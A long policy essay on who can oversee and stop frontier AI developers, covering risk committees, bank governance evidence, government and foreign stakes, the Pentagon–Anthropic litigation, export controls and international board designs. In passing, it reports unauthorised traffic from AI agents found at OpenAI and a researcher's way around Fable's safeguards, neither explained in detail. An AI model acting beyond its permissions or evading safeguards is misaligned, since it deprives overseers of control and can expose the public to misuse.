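Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would go further. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

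Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving them permanent access equal to an employee's, and that Sam Altman followed. Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision. The paper argues that the comparison fails because a bank does not pay its supervisor, and the supervisor has escalating powers, from asking questions to issuing orders, while an evaluator working inside an AI company can only warn or publish.

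One proposal is for developers to pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ supervisors. Each developer would sign a contract letting its supervisor halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. A contract could take effect sooner than a law, but a company facing an expensive halt could withdraw from it. Its proponents accept this and expect that legislation will eventually be needed.

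Government evaluators would be easier to make independent, since taxpayers could pay them and the regulator could act on what they found. But the regulator might still hesitate to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had wide powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met their certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with their models. The certifiers would compete on cost and method, which could produce better tests but could also lead developers to pick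 the least demanding certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a poor certifier's licence.

Ball gives a good reason to make rules for companies instead of individual models, whoever supervises them. Developers update their models almost every week, and some legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training missed a new generation of reasoning models. A rule for the company can also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally. A risk committee's duties would stay the same when the technology changed.

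### Has anyone ever used the stop?

A company can satisfy many of these rules on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing developers with three questions that they should answer in public:

1. Which people in the company can stop a project, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they think it is wrong?
3. What will the company do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to examine?

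An answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested in front of independent observers. If nobody has done either, the company should admit it. The paper calls an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact".

OpenAI could answer part of the first question well by naming Kolter and citing the two delays that the SSC has asked for. But the company accepted both, so neither shows what would happen if it refused. The members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are public, but the company has not announced that they have ever stopped anything.

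A company can test a stop order before an emergency. The committee's chair could order staff to withdraw a minor model while observers time how long it takes to cut off every customer and internal user. They might find that only two engineers know how to do it, or that a contract with a cloud provider gets in the way. The test would not show whether the chair would give the same order if it cost $184 million a day.

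The number of projects a committee stops is not enough to judge it by, since it might stop many because it is alert or because the engineers keep sending it dangerous ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They would have companies record each challenge before the decision, along with the name of anyone who overrode it. Staff could game this count by raising weak objections and then dropping them, so an outsider would have to read a sample of the records.

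The paper supports its proposals mainly with analogies. It lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to ship quarantine, and admits that several failed badly. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit if companies keep more records. The paper's test is still useful because it takes little effort and anyone can apply it.

### Evidence from banks

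Banks offer better evidence than analogies, because researchers can compare many of them over a long period. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored each one yearly on the strength and independence of its risk management. The score rose if the bank had a chief risk officer, if that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if their pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected whether the board's risk committee met often and had an independent member with banking experience.

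The paper then measured each bank's average loss on the 5% of trading days in a year when its shares had their lowest returns, about 13 days. Banks with higher scores had smaller losses on such days the following year. Those with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

Cautious banks may have both hired powerful risk officers and avoided dangerous loans, so the risk officers may deserve less of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and used other statistical methods to deal with this problem, but only an experiment could remove it. In another study with similar results, *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported directly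 to the board rather than to the chief executive.

The evidence on expert directors is less encouraging. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. The experts seem to have supported the risks, perhaps because they understood that shareholders would gain from them while conditions stayed good.

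Expertise therefore helps only if directors have a reason to use it for safety. An AI researcher on the board of an ordinary company might recognise that a model was dangerous, but might also give colleagues the confidence to release it. OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore profit in safety decisions reduces this problem, and a law could extend the rule to other developers. Judging by the evidence from banking, a powerful risk officer with direct access to the board looks like a better first requirement than a quota of experts.

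The banking results may also overstate how much the same arrangements would achieve at an AI company. Banks can estimate losses from long records of defaults, but nobody has comparable data on AI disasters. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people outside the company and never affect its share price.

### Can part-time directors know enough?

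Outside directors depend on managers for most of what they know. A director who spends 250 hours a year on the job has about five hours a week to follow a company with thousands of employees. Managers decide which tests to run, which results to put in the summary and how alarming to make them sound. They can mislead a board without lying, by leaving out a result they consider unimportant.

Even people inside a company can miss a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A director reading the engineers' summaries could not have done better. The audit uncovered the problem, which supports having auditors who look for trouble without waiting for someone to report it.

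These arrangements give directors several sources of information that the chief executive does not control: the chief risk officer, the auditors, anonymous reports and outside evaluators. If all of them depend on the same test results, any mistakes in those results will affect them all. A risk committee therefore needs some money and computing power of its own to have a different team repeat the most important tests.

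Time for independent checks may be harder to find than money. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They also want each developer to state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. Otherwise a developer may start training a new model before anyone has resolved the problems in the last one, leaving even a well-informed committee to discuss a model that engineers have already replaced.

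Good information does not protect directors from a founder who can replace them, so supporters of this view cannot ignore ownership. They could ask for a law requiring a company to give a regulator its reasons for removing a chief risk officer or risk committee member. Britain already goes further with banks, where regulators must approve the chief risk officer and the chair of the risk committee before either can start work.

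## The case for a national government's say over the board

Some politicians want governments to hold a seat on the boards of AI developers, or to decide who else may hold one. This would go further than the role of regulators who approve a bank's risk officer but do not sit on its board.

Supporters of government authority over the board point out that some models can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which makes the models useful to an army or an intelligence service. Governments already decide who may make and export weapons, and supporters see no reason to leave comparable decisions to directors whom voters cannot choose or remove. A government also has secret intelligence about foreign threats, and it can restrain every developer in the country at once, so that a cautious company does not lose customers to a reckless one.

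The view has supporters on both the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders objects to a few technology owners deciding the future of AI with "no democratic input", according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", will decide the future of the armed forces.

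The same reasoning applies to foreign governments. A director who answered to one could learn where a developer keeps its models and how well it guards them, and could vote on whether to build data centres in that government's territory.

### Golden shares

A golden share is a special share that gives a government vetoes or a board seat, whatever its stake. In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on condition that the American company issue one. It works as follows:

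1. U.S. Steel's charter creates a single share of "Class G" stock. The share pays nothing and the government cannot sell it, according to the law firm Cravath.
2. The share lets the president appoint one independent director, as another law firm explains in Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*.
3. The company must get consent from the president, or someone the president designates, before it takes certain steps. These include moving its headquarters, sending production abroad and cutting its promised investment.
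4. If the president refuses, the company cannot go ahead.

Nippon wanted these powers to lapse after three or four years, but they have no end date, according to The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger with US Steel*. They soon had an effect. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, but reversed the decision after the administration objected.

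No frontier developer is known to have issued a golden share. OpenAI would generally need the OpenAI Foundation's written consent to issue a government share with a vote on directors. Anthropic would have to amend its charter, so its founders' 50.1% of the general vote would count heavily.

The vetoes would matter more than the seat, since one director would have only one vote in seven. A veto works well for blocking a single identifiable event, such as a sale to a foreign buyer. It works less well for safety, because officials would have to judge test results before each release, and a veto cannot make a company do something it has decided against.

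### Ordinary shares in public hands

Sanders wants a much larger public stake. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) describes a one-time tax that would require AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales to hand over half their stock. The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, seven commissioners to vote the shares and block decisions that hurt Americans. The government would also get equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

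At a company with special shares, board representation is the more important part of the plan. If the public fund held half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have just under 25% of the general vote, because the founders' share always carries 50.1%. According to TAG24, the bill has virtually no chance of passing.

Shares without board seats give the public money but very little control over a company. Chivers (2026) reports in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its stock, without the board positions that Sanders wants. That stake would have been worth nearly $43 billion at OpenAI's July 2026 valuation. The government's stake of almost 10% in the chip maker Intel also came without a board seat.

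### Citizenship rules for directors

A company's charter or bylaws can set qualifications for its directors, including citizenship. A government that wants such a rule to last must also stop shareholders from repealing it.

The British government has a say over the board of BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company, through a special share worth £1. The company cannot change certain articles of its constitution without the government's consent. For many years those articles required the chief executive and most directors to be British. They also limit foreigners' votes.

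The United States used a sale to get a similar result at TikTok. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American business or see it banned. In January 2026 a joint venture took over, with a majority-American board of seven and ByteDance's stake held to 19.9%. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, each own 15%. One of the seven directors is an MGX executive, so a foreign state is still represented on the board despite the American majority.

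No American frontier developer is known to have a citizenship rule for its whole board. Such a rule would be simple to check, but citizenship is weak evidence of loyalty, since a citizen can work for a foreign investor. The rule could also exclude a foreigner who knows more about AI safety than anyone else available.

### Security agreements with foreign owners

The Pentagon requires a company that wants clearance for classified work to disclose its foreign owners, lenders and directors. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then decides whether a foreigner could influence the company and, if so, what to do about it.

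If a foreign investor has a board seat but not control, a security control agreement restricts what its director can see. If the foreigner controls the company, the usual choice is a special security agreement. The owner keeps some directors, but American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the owner must outnumber them. A committee of cleared directors and managers supervises classified work. In the most sensitive cases, a proxy agreement transfers nearly all the owner's votes to cleared citizens and leaves the owner a few decisions, such as whether to sell the company.

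BAE's American subsidiary operates under a special security agreement. The British parent receives the profits and appoints some of the directors, but cannot see everything the subsidiary does.

No frontier developer has announced an agreement of this kind. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the agency has presumably examined its foreign investors. The method would suit a foreign-owned developer that wanted American military work. However, it protects secrets and does not make the cleared directors cautious about releasing a model.

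### Small Chinese state stakes

Chinese state bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in the subsidiaries of several internet companies. Each stake is too small to matter financially, but an agreement attached to it lets the state appoint a director and sometimes gives it a veto.

In 2021 a company owned by three state entities, including a fund set up by China's internet regulator, bought 1% of a subsidiary that runs ByteDance's Chinese apps and gained one of the three seats on its board. A state fund paid 10.7 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, and gained a board seat and a veto over some content decisions.

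Small state stakes are known to have been used at a company that builds advanced AI models, unlike golden shares, citizenship rules and security agreements. The Chinese government has a small stake in a subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops the Doubao models, and a seat on that subsidiary's board. It has no such seat at the parent company, which is registered abroad. It also has many other ways to influence ByteDance, so it is hard to tell how much the seat adds.

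### Foreign state funds that own shares

Foreign governments already own parts of American developers through their investment funds.

| Developer | State-owned or state-backed investors | What their shares can do | Seat on the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority, MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Any Class A shares vote, but the founders have 50.1% | None |
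| OpenAI | MGX | Help remove directors, but not appoint them | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Oman Investment Authority, Saudi Arabia's Humain | Class A shares have one vote each, against Elon Musk's 82.4% | None known |

GIC was one of two lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. A fund with 2% of Anthropic's Class A shares would have about 1% of the general vote and no part in choosing the trust's directors.

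American law encourages foreign funds to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review even a small foreign investment in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, an observer's seat or access to private technical information.

Investors can still gain influence through their money, which a rule about board seats and votes does not prevent. In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, Dario Amodei acknowledged that Gulf investors could gain some soft power, because a company that hopes they will invest in its next funding round finds it harder to refuse them.

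### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also put pressure on a developer without owning shares in it. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

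Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' output, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

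The Pentagon argues that it cannot rely on a supplier that claims a say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. He also warned that the company might alter or disable a model during a war. Thayer (2026), of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty Anthropic's conditions created for the military.

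Anthropic answers that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI permits kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It says it has never objected to a particular military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

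OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and says its contracts also prohibit mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI's limits are worded as strictly as Anthropic's, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to who would interpret them and how publicly Anthropic defended them.

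### Two courts, two results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

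The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even without a bad motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

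The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, so civilian agencies can use Claude and contractors can use it in their other business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in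 three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

The pressure has not made Anthropic drop its two restrictions. But the company told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and few shareholders could threaten a loss that large.

### The export controls of June 2026

The government's other intervention worked much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A foreign director would presumably have needed a licence to examine the models too. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice,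 so it switched both models off for everyone.

Accounts of the reason for the letter differ. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces it to a researcher at Amazon who had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive warned officials. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes, yet its warning led to a halt that no shareholder could have ordered. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that models already on the market had it too. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

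Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on the security of these and future models, and to report malicious use, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back. In the same week, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

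These events strengthen one part of the case for government power, since officials with a serious warning could stop a model within days. They also weaken the case for a board seat, because the government did not need one. Hoefer worries that private letters can build up into a set of rules that nobody has debated. The government did not publish the June letter, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified it.

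### Capture by whoever governs

Any power given to a government passes to whoever wins the next election. U.S. Steel's charter even gives the vetoes to Trump personally while he is president, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. PublicSource reports that under any other president they belong to the Treasury and Commerce departments. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, he called it a "radical left, woke company". A president with a golden share could punish a critic by refusing consent to a merger, and might not have to give a reason that a court could review.

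Sanders's answer is a Senate-confirmed commission. This would help only if the president could not dismiss its members, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. A better safeguard would be a short public list of veto powers, with written reasons for each veto that a judge can review. Supporters can also argue that a published list is easier to challenge than a private letter. But a golden share would not replace export controls or procurement bans, so a hostile president would have all three.

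Elected governments do not always want more caution. In February the administration demanded that Anthropic remove limits on its models, and in June it shut off two of the models. Both decisions put national security first, and a government director would probably do the same when national security conflicted with the safety of people in other countries.

### Owner and regulator at once

A government that owned shares in a developer it regulates would have the same reason as the OpenAI Foundation to want the company to grow, and might regulate it less strictly. Thubron notes in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that critics of the proposed stakes have raised this conflict. Voters who expected a yearly payment from a public fund might object to a safety order that cut the fund's value.

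A golden share avoids this conflict of interest because it has no claim on profits. A government that wants money from AI can tax the companies, which gives it a less direct interest in their growth. Sanders's plan is the most exposed to the conflict because it would combine ownership and control. TAG24 points out that Norway's state fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits itself to 10% of any listed company.

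### Foreign customers

Foreign governments and companies may not want to depend on a developer whose board includes an American official. The United States has reacted this way to Chinese companies. After the Chinese state took a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, Senator Marco Rubio called for a ban on TikTok. The US government now restricts the use of DeepSeek's models on supply-chain grounds, according to *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026).

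One reply is that customers abroad already face the risk. The June letter cut off every foreign user of two models even though no official sat on Anthropic's board, so a seat might change less than it seems. Still, a seat would be permanent and visible, and it could let the government learn early about contracts with other countries.

Keeping foreign governments off the board is easier to defend than giving the home government a seat. It denies foreign governments a route to secrets and doesn't give a president a new way to reward or punish the company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) already has much of the power to do this.

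## The case for a board shared among countries

When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, people worldwide lost access to them, but only Americans could vote for the government responsible. Supporters of a shared board think no single nation should control a technology that affects everyone, so they want several countries to choose the people who oversee it. They would also set a voting cap, which limits the share of votes or seats that one country or holder may have, so that the largest country cannot decide alone.

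Some supporters also fear dictatorship. A government with sole control of the most capable AI could use it to dominate other countries or its own citizens. In a coalition, each country worries that the others will dominate it, so each has a reason to demand checks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, adds that few leaders of democracies want to rule without limits. One country might elect such a leader, but most members of a democratic coalition are unlikely to do so at the same time.

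A joint project might also reduce the pressure to race. If the countries best able to build frontier models worked together, they could pause for a few months to study a dangerous model without losing ground to one another.

### How national today's boards are

No frontier developer appears to reserve board seats for particular countries or regions. American companies describe their directors' careers, most of which are American, but seldom state their citizenship, so it is hard to count foreign directors exactly. Only one of the nine directors of OpenAI's company and one of Anthropic's seven seem to have their main job with a foreign business. They are David Vélez of Nubank, a bank founded in Brazil, and Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, a Swiss company. Mistral's founders are French and DeepSeek's is Chinese.

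### Votes by investment or by country

Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran a global satellite network, gave the most votes to the countries that used the network most. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. They estimated each country's use from its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes.

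According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat's rules guaranteed that the American share of the votes would never fall below 50.5%, so the United States could block any decision. But to pass fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans had to win some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

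Permanent rules replaced the interim ones in 1973 and gave the United States less power. Intelsat (1971) tied each member's investment to its share of the network's use, and put a board of about twenty governors in charge. A governor's votes still depended mainly on investment, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. Any excess went in equal parts to the other governors. Under the voting rules in JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy on the website of Japan's space agency, the board could settle a substantive question without unanimity in either of two ways:

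- at least four governors, with two-thirds of the votes between them, supported the proposal;
- all the governors except three supported it, however many votes they had.

Under the two-thirds rule, a country with 40% of the votes could defeat any proposal alone, because the others had only 60%. The alternative rule prevented that country from blocking a proposal that nearly everyone else wanted. On a board of twenty, the United States would have needed three allies to block a proposal under this rule.

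Small members had some protection too. Five or more from the same region could share a governor however little they had invested, with at most five such governors in total. Every state also had one vote in a separate assembly, which considered general policy and amendments to the agreement.

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, one vote on the governing council, even though richer members generally pay more. Most decisions need a simple majority. Budgets, new research programmes and the choice of a director-general need two-thirds, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. The largest contributor can therefore be outvoted on how its money is spent, although the council can limit how much of a programme's cost any one member has to pay.

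Equal votes are easier to accept at CERN than they would be at a frontier developer. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available to everyone, so a country that loses a vote gives up little it could have used against a rival. Frontier models have military uses, and their developers keep them secret.

### Seats by region

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, limits the seats a region can hold instead of limiting votes. It is an ordinary California corporation, so a body can share its board among regions without a treaty. *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* provides for sixteen voting directors, made up of the president and fifteen others put forward by a nominating committee and several internet groups. Not counting the president, each of five regions must have at least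 one director and can have no more than five. North Americans can therefore hold at most six of the sixteen seats, including the president's.

An Intelsat governor voted on behalf of the members he or she represented. ICANN's directors, by contrast, must act as individuals in the organisation's interests, and its bylaws bar government officials from serving as directors. Governments have an advisory committee, which sends one non-voting member to board meetings. ICANN's arrangement fits company law better than Intelsat's, because company directors cannot simply follow instructions from whoever appointed them.

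The regional limit can force a board to lose a member it wants to keep. In 2024 ICANN's board had five North Americans, the maximum allowed, including its chair, Tripti Sinha. Acorn Newsbot, a news feed on a domain-name forum, described a scenario in which the nominating committee would have to replace her.

ICANN's rule would be the easiest for a developer to copy. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so as vacancies arise they could limit each region to two of the five seats. They could also look abroad for the three directors they appoint without anyone's consent. OpenAI's Foundation could do the same for its own board and the company's.

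### States as shareholders

Airbus's shareholders include public investors and three governments. France, Germany and Spain once had vetoes over strategic decisions at its parent company, then called EADS, according to Australian Aviation's *EADS approves corporate overhaul* (2013). In December 2012 they agreed to give up the vetoes and limit their stakes to about 12% each for France and Germany and about 4% for Spain. In EADS's announcement (2012), its chief executive, Tom Enders, who had an obvious interest in more freedom to run the company, welcomed a future "without any outside interference from specific shareholders".

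The company's articles now forbid any shareholder to have more than 15% of the shares or votes, alone or with partners. Airbus' *Universal Registration Document 2023* (2024) explains how it enforces the cap:

1. Airbus notifies a shareholder who exceeds 15%. The excess shares immediately lose their votes and dividends.
2. The shareholder has two weeks to get back under the limit.
3. If it fails, all its shares lose their votes and dividends, and the excess shares pass to an independent Dutch foundation.
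4. The foundation votes those shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders, and must eventually sell them. The former owner keeps the right to the money.

A bidder can escape the cap by making a public offer that leaves it with at least 80% of the shares. The three governments are exempt when they act together, but have agreed to stay below 30%. They had 25.9% of the votes at the end of 2023, and Zonebourse's *Actionnariat Airbus SE Deutsche Boerse AG* (2026) shows almost the same stakes in June 2026. Some changes to the articles need 75% of the votes cast, so the three can block these by voting together. They also promised in 2012 to oppose changes to certain governance rules whenever any one of them asked, so Spain, with a 4% stake, can call on about a quarter of the votes against such changes.

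None of the governments can appoint an Airbus director directly. France and Germany can each approve or reject three outside directors of the subsidiary that holds their sensitive military work, but cannot propose them. Two of those three must also sit on the main board. AIN's *EADS cleans its state shareholder act* (2012) describes this as two seats for each country on a board of twelve. The 2012 agreement also required most directors to be EU nationals, so its nationality rule covered many countries, while BAE's served only one.

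Another rule lets a minority of directors delay some decisions but not veto them. Airbus' *Powers* lists decisions that need at least ten directors at the meeting, such as choosing the chief executive or moving the headquarters. On a board of twelve, three directors could stop the meeting by staying away. The company can then call another meeting that needs only eight directors, so the four whom France and Germany had approved could not stop it by staying away.

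Airbus is the best precedent for a listed developer, because it shows that a company can limit several governments' power while selling most of its shares to the public. But it grew out of French, German and Spanish companies, so those governments had a stake to bargain with from the start. Most governments that would want a share of OpenAI or Anthropic have no such stake.

### A panel that the company pays for

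Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from several regions, decides disputes about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow its rulings on individual cases but not its policy recommendations, and the board has no power over Meta's directors. In 2022 the board added members from Egypt, Mexico and the United States, bringing the total to 23. Harris (2022), writing for Meta in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board*, said that the company and the board had selected the new members together.

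A trust separates the panel from Meta, which funds it. According to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*, the trust owns a company that employs the panel's staff, and the trustees protect the panel's independent judgment. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, calls the trust irrevocable, so Meta should not be able to take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta can still decide whether to give more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the panel running through 2028, Reuters reports.

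Meta carried out about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations its Oversight Board made between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a good record for advice the company was free to ignore, though small and large changes count equally. It is weak evidence of how an AI developer would respond to a board's decisions about releases, because an order to hold back a model could cost the developer billions, while restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing.

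A panel on AI would need strict rules about conflicts of interest. Stephen Neal, who chairs the Oversight Board's trust, is also a director of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the companies such a panel would oversee.

### The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Under Forethought's January 2026 proposal, several governments would jointly own a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Member countries would forbid anyone else to train a model without the project's approval if the training used more than 10^27 computing operations, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. Private developers would keep their boards, but those boards would lose the final say over the largest models.

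The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal divides the equity as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
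| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't attack members or train frontier models without permission. These countries would share half of the 10% equally and the other half according to population.

Votes are allocated by equity, but companies and private individuals get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, which include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what values the AI may have, deciding when to deploy a model and amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

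Forethought presents all this as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Counting the votes reveals one problem.

### Counting the votes

Suppose first that all the equity carries votes. The United States then has 52% of the votes, so it can make any ordinary decision alone and block any major one.

To pass a major decision, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, or about 31% of the other members' votes. Intelsat's interim rules were almost equally demanding, since the United States needed another 12.5 points, which was also about 31% of the other members' votes.

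The eight other founders can supply those points, since together with the United States they have 67%, barely over two-thirds. If the eight hold equal stakes of 1.875% each and only five of them agree with the United States, the total is 61.4%. That meets the requirement for six founders to agree, but the proposal still needs 5.3 points from other countries. Any four founders can also block a major decision, even if they hold only 7.5% of the equity between them.

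Now suppose that companies buy the whole 23%. Their shares carry no votes, so only the countries' 77% counts. The American share of the votes is then

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%,

which is more than two-thirds. The United States no longer needs anyone else's votes for a major decision. More generally, if companies hold *c*% of the equity, the United States reaches two-thirds when

52 ÷ (100 − *c*) ≥ 2/3, which means *c* ≥ 22.

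The same thing happens at the beginning, before anyone has bought any of the 23%, if unsold shares have no votes. If countries that receive free equity without joining also cannot vote, only the founders would vote at first, and the American share would be even higher, at 52 of 67 points, or 77.6%. The proposal is unclear about whether these countries can vote, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

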